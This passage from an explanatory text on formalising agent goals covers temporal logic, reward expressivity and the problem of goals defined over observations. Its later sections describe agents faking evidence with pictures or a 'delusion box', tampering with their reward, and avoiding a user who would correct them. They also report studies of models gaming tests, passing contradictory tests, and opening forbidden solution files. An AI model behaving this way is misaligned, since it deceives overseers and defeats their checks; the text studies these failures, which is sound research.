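Within a sequence, "eventually" refers to the first time the agent reaches g, after which it must move on to the next sub-goal. If any toss could count, a robot that favoured Ann could keep tossing the coin until it landed heads. The definition used by Richens and colleagues prevents this, because a first toss of tails rules out the sequence that ends with Ann.

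Full temporal logic has an "always" operator, which this fragment omits. A finite stretch of history is enough to satisfy any goal built from Now, Next and Eventually, but it cannot establish that the kitchen door will stay closed forever. The maintenance goals of the previous section, including most safety requirements, therefore need full temporal logic.

The example that Richens and colleagues work through is a robot that looks after machines. It has to repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair is a fixed series of actions a₁, …, a_N, each of which must produce the right outcome s₁, …, s_N, while the report can happen at any time:

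ψ₁ = ⟨[s₁, a₁], ○[s₂, a₂], …, ○[s_N, a_N]⟩

ψ₂ = ◇[with the engineer, report]

The whole goal is ψ = ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂. Suppose the repair has three steps, each of which works with probability 0.9, and the robot finds an engineer with probability 0.8. Its battery lasts for only one of the two attempts. The repair succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, which is less than 0.8, so the best policy is to look for the engineer.

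Richens and colleagues define an agent as having a failure rate of at most δ if its probability of achieving the goal is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any policy can achieve. With δ = 0.1, the robot needs a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it may choose either course. With δ = 0.05, it needs at least 0.76, so it must look for the engineer.

### Competence and world models

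Their main theorem shows that an agent which is competent at enough goals of this kind must encode a model of its environment. They assume that the agent sees the full state and does not choose at random. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. (The robot with the limited battery violates this last condition. If it could always recharge and keep looking, it would find the engineer with probability 1.) Suppose that the agent's failure rate is at most δ for every goal of depth n or less, where n > 1. Then anyone who can present it with goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

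|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 0.5, the bound has these values:

| Failure rate | n = 101 | n = 1,001 | n = 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| δ = 0.9 | 0.224 | 0.071 | 0.022 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy must encode an accurate model if it maintains that rate on very long sequences. The bound on the model's error is weak for rare events. With P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and n = 1,001, the error can be 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not encode whether the event is possible.

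The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose that the sandwich robot's grip fails with probability 0.3 whenever it tries to pick up the sandwich, and we want to find this number from its behaviour. We ask it to try ten times, returning to the same position after each attempt, and give it two ways to succeed. If its first action is a, it succeeds if the grip fails at most r times. If its first action is b, it succeeds if the grip fails more than r times. A perfect agent picks whichever is more likely:

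| r | Probability of at most r failures | Probability of more than r failures | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | b |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | b |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | a |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | a |

The agent switches at r = 3, which suggests a failure probability of about 3/10. More attempts give a finer scale. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. With δ = 0.4, for example, it only needs a success probability of 0.6 × 0.617 = 0.37 at r = 2, so it could already choose a there. The proof uses only n goals for each transition, so the agent does not have to be good at every goal of depth n.

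Goals that concern only the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent for such goals need not encode any transition probabilities. It only has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired result, so it will choose the same action whether two actions' chances of success are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.51 and 0.50.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. Even so, the extracted model's average error fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04.

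The theorem does not establish whether the agent uses the extracted model for planning. It also does not show what the agent wants, because the goals come from the person asking the questions. That person also supplies the states used to express the goals, and the model describes transitions between those states.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether agents can meet the theorem's condition at great depth. They prove that if an agent chooses actions from only the current state and the goal, and is not perfect, then for any failure rate δ below 1 there is a goal deep enough that the agent fails at a higher rate. Small shortfalls multiply across sub-goals, so an agent that completes each sub-goal 90% as often as an optimal agent would complete fifty in a row only about 0.5% as often (0.9⁵⁰).

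They therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best success probability depends on that transition alone. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is δ < 0.5, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.037 at n = 100, about half the earlier theorem's 0.075. At n = 1,000 it is 0.032, worse than the earlier theorem's 0.024, because the part that depends on δ does not shrink as n grows. Their certification procedure also needs the true value of P to check the agent against, so it suits environments that somebody already understands.

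### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit arises because the proof uses choices between two options. An agent that tosses a coin between a and b succeeds with probability one half, whatever r is. This is at least half of the best probability, so the agent's failure rate is at most 0.5, but its choices contain no information about the grip.

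Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough if the agent does not choose at random. The goals in the original proof join a huge number of sequences by "or", one for each order in which the failures could occur, while his use only two sequences at a time. For example, one could ask the robot to choose between a failure on the first attempt, with probability p, and k successful attempts in a row, with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. When p = 0.3, three successes have probability 0.343 and four have 0.240, so a perfect agent prefers three successes to one failure, and one failure to four successes. These two answers place p between 0.276 and 0.318. With such questions, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

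More surprisingly, his theorem still holds under partial observability, even if every state produces the same observation. An agent that can never tell where it is must therefore still encode the transition probabilities. This follows from the choice of goals, which do not penalise delay. To attempt the pick-up ten times, the agent can move at random, because it will eventually be in the right place and take the right action as often as necessary. The only decision that matters is the first one, between a and b, and for that the agent needs to know p but not its own position. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

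How much knowledge of the world an agent's competence implies also depends on how far its goals refer to the true states. If the goals referred to observations, and all states looked the same, an agent could be perfect without knowing anything about transitions, since nothing it did would change what it saw. It is an open problem which transitions one could recover from an agent with observation goals in less extreme cases.

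### What a reward can express

Reinforcement learning usually restricts the goal much more than temporal logic does. The utility of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards, and each reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. According to the "reward hypothesis", such rewards can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis by separating the task a designer has in mind from the reward she uses to convey it. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

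To see how this happens, imagine a robot that alternates between the kitchen and the room and plays a high or a low tone whenever it arrives. The state records only where it is. Its owner wants different tones in the two places, so there are two acceptable policies: high in the kitchen and low in the room, or the reverse. Let K_high, K_low, R_high and R_low be the total discounted rewards for playing each tone in each place. If both acceptable policies are to be optimal, then

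K_high + R_low = K_low + R_high = M,

where M is the highest value that any policy can reach. The unacceptable policies, with the same tone in both places, have the values K_high + R_high and K_low + R_low. These add up to 2M, and neither can exceed M, so both must equal M. Every reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

In a DeepMind post about their paper, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that must go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which its position doesn't show. Another counterexample in the paper, which requires a particular action in a state the robot never reaches, is less convincing. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the reward fails to separate the two policies in that example only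 because neither ever visits that state.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on small environments, typically with four states and three actions, which allow 81 deterministic policies. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly all settings, some of these sets could not be expressed by any reward, and the share that could be expressed fell as the policies in a set became less alike. The designer also has to know the environment, because a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

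When the algorithm finds no reward, the state may be missing something, and Abel and colleagues suggest in the paper's extended abstract that the algorithm could be used to detect this. If the grid robot's state includes its last direction, a reward can penalise turning back. Another remedy, which leaves the state unchanged, is a reward machine, which adds a small memory to the reward function so that the reward can depend on what has happened so far. A third is to use several rewards and set a minimum for each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that this can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the robot with the tones, one reward counts high tones and another counts low tones, and requiring some of each excludes exactly the two unacceptable policies.

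A single Markov reward also cannot express many goals that researchers take seriously. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate examined multi-objective, risk-sensitive and "modal" tasks, and found that a single Markov reward cannot express most tasks in each class.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of writing down an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can, in every finite environment. The policies in their comparison depend only on the current state. Temporal logic and Markov reward can each express rankings that the other cannot.

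If nothing in the environment is random, every deterministic policy either satisfies a temporal logic formula or does not, so a formula cannot rank three such policies from best to worst, whereas a Markov reward can. However, the probability of satisfying a formula can jump as the policy changes, while the value under a discounted reward changes smoothly. Suppose the goal is that the kitchen door stays closed forever, and a robot opens it with probability ε at each step. If ε is 0, the goal holds with probability 1. If ε is above 0, the door eventually opens, so the probability is 0. With a reward of −1 for each opening, the value is −ε/(1 − γ), which approaches zero gradually as ε does. No discounted reward can rank the policy with ε = 0 above all the others and treat the others as equal, and neither can a reward machine.

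One of the more powerful options is an arbitrary function U from histories to numbers, with policies ranked by the expected value of U. This cannot express every ranking. Suppose someone wants the sandwich to arrive with probability at least 0.5 and does not care how much higher the probability is, as in Simon's rule of accepting any action whose expected payoff reaches a threshold. If U is higher for histories with a delivery, its expected value keeps rising as the probability goes from 0.5 to 1. If U is not higher for those histories, a probability of 0.6 does not rank above 0.4. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are too general to optimise in practice.

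### The triviality objection

A function over histories can express the fair coin toss and the wish that humans remain in control, but the same freedom creates a problem. For any deterministic policy π, define

U_π(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π would choose, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets utility 1 with certainty, and no policy can do better. This works for a twitching robot, a thermostat and a program that loses every game of chess. So we can't predict anything about what a system will do from the fact that it maximises some utility function over histories.

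The objection matters because of an argument about money pumps. Byrnes contrasts two essays on it, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) and Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Yudkowsky describes a restaurant customer who pays a cent to exchange a pineapple pizza for a mushroom pizza, then another cent to change back, and so on. This seems self-defeating, and Yudkowsky concludes that agents which avoid such waste will act as if they maximised a utility function. Shah replies that if preferences can concern whole histories, no behaviour is evidence of a mistake. Byrnes explains that the customer might not care about pizza at all and might consider the cents well spent because they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth.

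The obvious reply is to restrict the utility function to states. Suppose the customer's utility depends only on the final pizza and the remaining money, and more money is better. After two exchanges the customer has the original pizza and two cents less, which is worse than making no exchange. This is true whatever the two pizzas are worth, so the customer isn't maximising a utility function of this kind. With the restriction, the theory therefore rules out some behaviour.

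But it does so only under further conditions. The function must not be constant, because a constant function makes every behaviour optimal, including the exchanges. The assumption about money excludes this case. The function must also leave out actions. For any policy π that depends only on the state, a Markov reward of 1 when the agent does what π does in the current state, and 0 otherwise, makes π optimal. Finally, the state must not contain a record of the past. If the description of the restaurant includes the number of trips the waiter has made, a utility function over states can favour a high number, and the exchanges are rational again. If it includes a complete log, functions of the state rule out no more behaviour than functions of the history do. So what the reply rules out depends on how one describes the states, much as what counts as a goal does in Wellman and Doyle's raincoat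 example.

The restriction also excludes goals that people actually have. Byrnes wants an AI system that compares plans by how many paperclips they ultimately produce and by how well they fit the idea that the humans remain in control. Only the number of paperclips is a fact about the final state. He agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful future systems will probably have preferences about the distant future, so he proposes adding the preference about human control to those.

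Requiring the utility function to be simple also gives the theory content. U_π contains a complete copy of π, so it is no shorter than a description of the behaviour. The goal At(sandwich, room) is much shorter than a table that lists an action for every state. It also yields predictions in new situations. For example, if someone locks the usual door, a robot with this goal will look for another way in. But the twitching robot has a policy that is simpler than most goals. Whether a short goal describes a given system better than a short policy is an empirical question, which the money-pump argument does not settle for capable systems in general. The answer can also depend on the vocabulary used to describe the world, because a goal that is short in one vocabulary may be long in another.

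Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from goals that somebody gives the agent, rather than inferring a utility function from its behaviour. They point out that one may be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts purely at random. Their definition instead uses how often the agent achieves the given goals compared with the best policy. A twitching robot fails this test for nearly every goal. The test shows what an agent can do when given a goal, but it doesn't identify a goal the agent would pursue without being given one.

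The objection also has less force when the utility function is chosen first. A designer who writes down a function over histories that favours fair coin tosses has excluded nearly all behaviour, including serving Ann first every day. The language's ability to express so much is an advantage for this purpose. The triviality arises only when an observer sees the behaviour first and can choose any function that fits it. Even then, the theory rules out some preferences. Someone who treats every delivery probability above 0.5 as equally good, and every lower one as worse, has preferences that no utility function over histories represents, although each policy they might choose is optimal for some such function. An observer could detect this only by knowing how the person ranks the policies they did not choose.

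## How a goal over observations can be met by false evidence

Suppose the sandwich robot's designers write its goal as a function f of the camera image, with f(o) = 1 when the image contains a sandwich and f(o) = 0 when it doesn't. What they care about is the goal classifier g, which is 1 when there is a sandwich in the room. On most days f and g agree. They come apart if four premises hold:

1. The agent's goal is a function of its observations.
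2. Several world states produce the same observation, and the designers would reject some of those states.
3. The agent can bring about one of the states they would reject.
4. Doing so is cheaper or more certain than doing what they wanted.

An agent that maximises the expected value of f will then bring about a state that its designers would reject. It may choose the plan even if it assigns a probability near zero to there being a sandwich in the room, because f doesn't depend on that probability.

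Premise 2 also means that no choice of f can solve the problem, because a function that rejects the image of a good printed picture also rejects every successful delivery. Premises 3 and 4 depend on the robot and the room, so the same f can be harmless in one robot and fail in another.

### A delivery and a picture

Suppose the robot has time for only one of two plans. If it tries to deliver a sandwich, it succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the room empty. If it puts a picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, the camera shows a sandwich with probability 0.99; otherwise the picture falls down and the camera shows an empty room. For simplicity, assume that the camera itself makes no errors.

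A robot that maximises f chooses the picture, which scores 0.99 against 0.8 for the delivery. A robot that maximises g chooses the delivery, because it still scores 0.8 and the picture scores 0. With the utilities from the first section (10 for the sandwich, 2 for the empty room and 0 for the picture), the delivery also has the higher expected utility, 8.4 against 0.02.

Making the first robot better at deliveries doesn't change its choice until its success rate passes 0.99. Making the picture harder to produce changes its choice sooner. If we subtract a penalty for effort from f, the robot delivers the sandwich as soon as the penalty for the picture is 0.19 more than the penalty for the delivery.

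If there is time for both plans, a robot that maximises f has a weak reason to deliver the sandwich as well. The picture falls down one time in a hundred, and a sandwich behind it would then satisfy f with probability 0.8. Delivering the sandwich therefore adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 to the probability of satisfying f, and the robot skips the delivery if the penalty for it is larger than that.

### The delusion box

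A picture fools one camera from one angle. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider the extreme case of an agent that controls everything it observes. They divide the world into an inner environment, which produces an observation oᵉ, and a delusion box, which applies a function d: O → O to that observation before the agent receives it. At each step t the agent chooses both the function and an ordinary action for the inner environment:

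a_t = ⟨d_t, aᵉ_t⟩ and o_t = d_t(oᵉ_t).

At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, and it assigns probability P(DB) to the box existing.

Ring and Orseau then ask what four kinds of agent would do. All four are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment consistent with its history and takes the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows what a utility function leads to when computation is unlimited.

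| Agent | What it maximises | What Ring and Orseau argue it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward, from 0 to 1, that arrives as part of each observation | Set the box to give a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | A value of 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, halved for each step of delay | Set the box to produce the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Set the box to produce an easily predictable sequence |
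| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments its history rules out | Avoid using the box consistently |

For the reward-seeking agent, let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than P(DB) · 1 per step, since the agent gets the full reward whenever the box exists. Not using it is worth less than P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1, which generously assumes the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

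P(DB) > 1 − P(DB)(1 − r̄), which is the same as P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work brings an average reward r̄ of 0.8, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83; if r̄ is 0.2, it is about 0.56. The threshold is always below 1 because r̄ is below 1. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, adds that the agent can bring P(DB) as close to 1 as it likes by exploring. The agent may switch at a lower probability than the threshold. For example, an agent that expects 0.8 from honest work whether or not there is a box, and nothing from trying a box that doesn't exist, switches when P(DB) reaches 0.8.

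The goal-seeking agent uses the box to save time. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies its goal has length n, and achieving the goal without the box takes l actions. Then P(DB) > 2ⁿ⁻ˡ is enough for the agent to use the box. The sandwich robot needs only one image (n = 1), while the delivery takes three actions (pick up, move, put down, so l = 3), which makes the threshold 2⁻² = 0.25. If the delivery took only one action, the threshold would be 1, which a probability cannot exceed, so on this argument the robot would have no reason to use the box.

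A prediction-seeking robot could set the box to show a blank image at every step, which it would always predict correctly. The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite preference, since it learns nothing about the inner environment from images it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argue this only for a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Hibbard points out, however, that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function is very specialised, whereas designers need a remedy that works for the many different goals they might give an agent.

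The reward-seeking agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of each observation alone, so it can still see its surroundings. This matters in the second half of the paper, where Ring and Orseau let the environment change the agent's code. In one special case they describe, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. A robot with all the false reward it could get would still have a reason to act on the world, because someone might reprogram it.

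Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, and Hibbard remarks that the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". For example, they assume that the agent has explored enough to make P(DB) as high as the argument needs. The inequality is simple algebra, so the open question is whether a real agent would ever be in the situation it describes. Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the agent's learned model of the environment.

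### Changing the score and changing the evidence

A reward-seeking robot might also be able to rewrite the program that computes its reward from the camera image. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. A remedy for the first may not prevent the second, though people often treat them as one problem.

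Let f_t be the scoring program as it will be at time t. An agent that predicts its future reward chooses the plan with the highest expected value of Σ f_t(o_t). If it can replace the program with one that returns 1 for every image, this sum becomes as large as possible. The remedy is for the agent to judge plans by the function it has now. At time k it predicts the observations that each plan would lead to and maximises the expected value of

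Σ f_k(o_t), summed over the times t after k.

Rewriting the program no longer helps, because the new program's output doesn't appear in this sum. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-modifying agent. Daniel Dewey uses the term "observation-utility maximiser" for an agent that judges plans by a utility function over its interaction history.

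We can add a third plan to the sandwich example, in which the robot rewrites the scoring program and succeeds with probability 0.999:

| Plan | Predicted future reward | Present function applied to predicted images | Probability of a sandwich in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a sandwich | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Put a picture in front of the camera | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Rewrite the scoring program | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |

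The agent that predicts its reward rewrites the program. The observation-utility agent rejects that plan because it predicts that the result would be images of an empty room, which its present function scores as 0. It still chooses the picture, because that function scores only images. Ring and Orseau similarly note that Schmidhuber's design would not stop an agent from using the delusion box.

*Stable Pointers to Value II* applies this to a system that uses a classifier of camera images to learn to build bridges. It concludes that either kind of agent could satisfy the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The trainers could add examples with a television in front of the camera, labelled as failures, but they can't anticipate every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays the same.

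An agent that judges plans by its current reward function may also resist correction. Everitt and colleagues use a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes the user's square, and the agent can change the function on its own at two other squares. An agent that predicts its future reward changes the function so that both objects count, and collects both. An agent that uses its current function, and foresees that a corrected function would guide its later actions, avoids the user and collects rocks.

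Everitt and colleagues' solution is an agent that plans as if its present reward function will also determine all of its later actions. It then has no reason to avoid the user or change the function, and in their example it ends up collecting diamonds. This assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the robot's code and would cooperate only with a certain kind of robot, it would have a reason to change the code.

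None of this protects the function's input. In another version of the grid world, the agent can see only four squares, and it can tape pictures of diamonds over its view of them. It covers all four and walks to the goal area, where the unchanged function counts four diamonds. Everitt and colleagues point out that it is surprisingly hard to define what has gone wrong, because a camera with a picture taped over it still shows whatever is in front of it. They therefore define tampering by the relationship between the observation and the features that matter for the task, such as whether there is a diamond in the square.

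### AI systems that satisfied the check

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, ran an experiment close to the camera case. They trained a robot's control program in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that receives eight camera frames and estimates the probability that the robot has completed the task. The researchers measured the true outcome from the simulator's state, which Robometer does not receive. As a control, they trained the same program with a reward based on that true state. Each row after the first averages five training runs:

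| Training reward | Opened the middle drawer | Failed, but opened the upper drawer further |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer's score | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| True completion of the task | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Robometer's score raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised its rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Someone who checked only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer openings. In the control, these hardly changed.

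Before training, successful attempts had an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer openings 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. This leaves about 0.18 for the remaining failures, in which the robot usually achieved little. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy π₀. The ideal outcome gives each attempt τ a probability proportional to

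π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β),

where r is the score and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Anything that scores above the average becomes more common under weak optimisation, whether or not it is a success. If we give every attempt the average score of its category and set β = 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer openings from 14% to 23%, not far from what happened.

They applied the same reasoning to another task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube while a second cube served as a decoy, and predicted that training would make the error more common in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, the robot's rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two it fell to zero. The drawer result also held on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer's score and 10.0% after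 training on true completion. The physical trials covered only the drawer task, with 120 trials for each condition.

This case differs slightly from that of the printed picture, because the images of the two drawers differ and a better function of the same images could have separated them. Robometer failed to use the difference. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a similar mistake by another model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The task was to put a toy monkey on a towel, and the model gave a perfect score of 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with the robot holding the monkey above the towel. The drawer robot also didn't need a plan to deceive anyone, since training made high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This shows what happens when people optimise a system against f, but not that the system has f as its own goal.

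Luo and colleagues found a repair. After each attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original position in the simulator, rendered the images again and gave those to Robometer. The new images don't show the wrong drawer moving, so the robot gains nothing from opening it. Wrong-drawer openings ended at about 16%, roughly the same as in the control. But producing these images requires the true state of the simulator, which a camera in a real room does not supply.

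For AI systems that write software, the check is usually a set of automatic tests. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) gave four recent models tasks from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written specification and a program can pass only by violating it. The models passed the tests this way in 78–100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark for cheating, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time, so the rate depends heavily on the situation.

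Instructions also affect how often a model opens off-limits files. In their own experiment, Roth and colleagues left the solution and the tests in a folder with a note saying the folder was not for exploring. GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks when it had no further warning, in 15.9% when the prompt told it to avoid unintended shortcuts, and in none when the prompt told it not to access solutions or tests.

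Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for the same problem in 3,810 runs that had passed the tests of five existing benchmarks. Language models judged each run, and a confirmed violation required evidence that the system had knowingly exploited the evaluation. On 49 SWE-Bench Pro programming tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor Claude Fable 5 had both passed, the rate of confirmed violations was 24% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Fable 5. The rate was 11% for the later Fable 5.1, on 36 tasks, and zero for GPT-6 Astra, on 96. The models ran under different conditions, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that greater ability does not always lead to more exploitation.

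In many of the violations, the system found the reference solution in the project's version history. Copying it may leave the software properly repaired, which would satisfy a goal about the final state but not a goal over histories that requires the system to work out the repair itself. ImpossibleBench is closer to the example of the picture of a sandwich, because the tests pass but the software does not do what the specification requires.

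### Reasons to define goals over observations

One advantage of defining goals over observations rather than world states is that the set of possible observation sequences stays the same when an agent replaces its model of the world, as de Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The function f takes camera images as input, and will still do so if the robot comes to believe that the room consists of entirely different kinds of things. De Blanc nevertheless finds this approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may manipulate it.

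Functions of observations are also easy to test. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function takes a string of bits as input, so one can run it on any input. Nobody can feed a world state into a program this way.

In principle, a function of observations and actions can avoid the problem completely. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy π reliably performs the task, the designers can use a function like U_π from the previous section, which gives reward only while the agent follows π. In the grid world with the taped pictures, this function would reward the agent for stepping up, stepping right and stopping. The agent can't get the reward by covering its lens, because that would depart from the policy. But the designers must already know the policy, in which case they could program the robot to follow it. A more useful function would reward success by many routes,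 but such a function is difficult to design when the agent can influence the evidence.

Better sensors may be enough to make a robot of limited ability deliver a real sandwich instead of faking the evidence. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that fools a camera with a picture, fools a scale with a rock of the right weight, and also fools a person who presses a button. Suppose the robot succeeds at these with probabilities 0.99, 0.9 and 0.85, independently, and that a real sandwich always passes all three checks. With only the camera and the scale, deception succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, which is higher than the 0.8 probability that a delivery succeeds. Adding the person lowers the probability of successful deception to 0.757, so the robot delivers the sandwich.

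A more capable robot that could fool each check with probability 0.99 would fool all three with probability 0.97. Delivery would become the better plan only with at least 23 such checks. Even 23 would be enough only if the robot had to fool them one at a time, and a delusion box replaces all the readings at once. Taylor and colleagues therefore doubt that ever more elaborate sensors will work for highly capable systems.

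An agent that uses the same camera to find its way around also has some reason to keep the view clear, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Deception may also be harder than doing the task. Taylor and colleagues observe that putting a sandwich in a room is probably easier than building a detailed virtual world, though this becomes less true as the task gets harder. A robot that could build a working delusion box with probability 0.5 would still prefer a delivery that succeeds with probability 0.8, but it would build the box if its task were to cure a disease and its chance of success were 0.05.

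## Defining utility inside the agent's world model

A robot that has just put a picture of a sandwich in front of its own camera can work out from the record of its actions, though not from the latest image alone, that there is no sandwich in the room. The main remedy for false evidence is therefore to compute utility from everything the agent has inferred about the world, rather than directly from its observations. Hibbard compares this to how he thinks about his dogs. They are out of sight and he can't hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. He bases that judgement on his mental model of the house.

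### Hibbard's model-based utility

Hibbard's agent computes its utility in three steps:

1. It learns a model q from its observation history h.
2. It uses q to infer probabilities for the model's latent variables, which are quantities it has to infer because it doesn't observe them.
3. It takes the expected value of a utility function defined on those variables.

For the first step, the agent looks for the program q with the highest value of P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits. The first factor favours models that fit the history, and the second favours short ones. One extra bit is worthwhile only if it makes the history more than twice as probable. The other two steps give

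u(h) = Σ_z u_q(h, z) · P(z | h, q).

Here z is one possible sequence of the model's internal states, and P(z | h, q) is the probability of that sequence given the history and the model. The function u_q(h, z) gives the utility if z actually happened, and the sum runs over every possible z.

Suppose the sandwich robot has an accurate model and an error-free camera, and two histories end with the same image of a sandwich. In the first, the robot carried a sandwich into the room, so P(z | h, q) is 1 for the real sandwich and u(h) = 10. In the second, it put a picture in front of the camera in an empty room, so P(z | h, q) is 1 for the picture and u(h) = 0. The two values differ because h includes the robot's actions. Hibbard stresses that without the actions, an agent could not take into account what it had done to its own senses.

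In the simpler of his two examples, the world contains a variable s that is either true or false. Every four steps, s takes a random value, which it keeps until the next draw. The agent has to guess the next value of s. Its sensor o shows s unless the agent switches on a delusion box. The designers can't refer to s by name because the agent hasn't learned its model yet. Instead, they specify "the environment variable that is observed", which the agent matches to a variable in its model after a training period.

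The agent can discover during training that s and o are different variables. If it switches the box on for a step or two and then off, o returns to its earlier value, so something else must have stored that value. The specification therefore matches s. In every four steps with the box off, the agent guesses correctly in three and is right half the time in the fourth, which gives an average utility of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box on, it can't see s and scores 0.5, so it leaves the box off. If the utility function compared the guess with o instead, the agent could make the sensor display its own guess and score 1 every time.

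In the other example, the agent has to name the value of a variable r that its sensors never show, though they do show two related variables, s and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. Normally s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true, and false if not, but with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value. With the box off, the agent always knows r, because it saw s one step earlier. With the box on, it has to calculate forward from its last accurate observation, and the uncertainty accumulates. The probability that it names r correctly is about 0.96 after 7 steps, 0.72 after 70 and 0.51 after 350.

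Hibbard's general argument is that a delusion box worsens an agent's estimates of the latent variables, which leads to worse choices. This relies on the world being hard to predict. He notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world doesn't need further observations, so it neither gains nor loses by using the box and is indifferent to it. He supports the argument with these two examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents.

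### Uncertainty about the utility function

Hibbard's designers know what they want but not how the agent will represent it. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, describes an agent that is uncertain about the utility function itself. It has a pool of candidate functions and takes the action a that maximises

Σ_h P(h | past, a) · Σ_u P(u | h) · u(h),

where h is now a complete history that might follow from a, and P(u | h) is the probability the agent would give to candidate u after that history.

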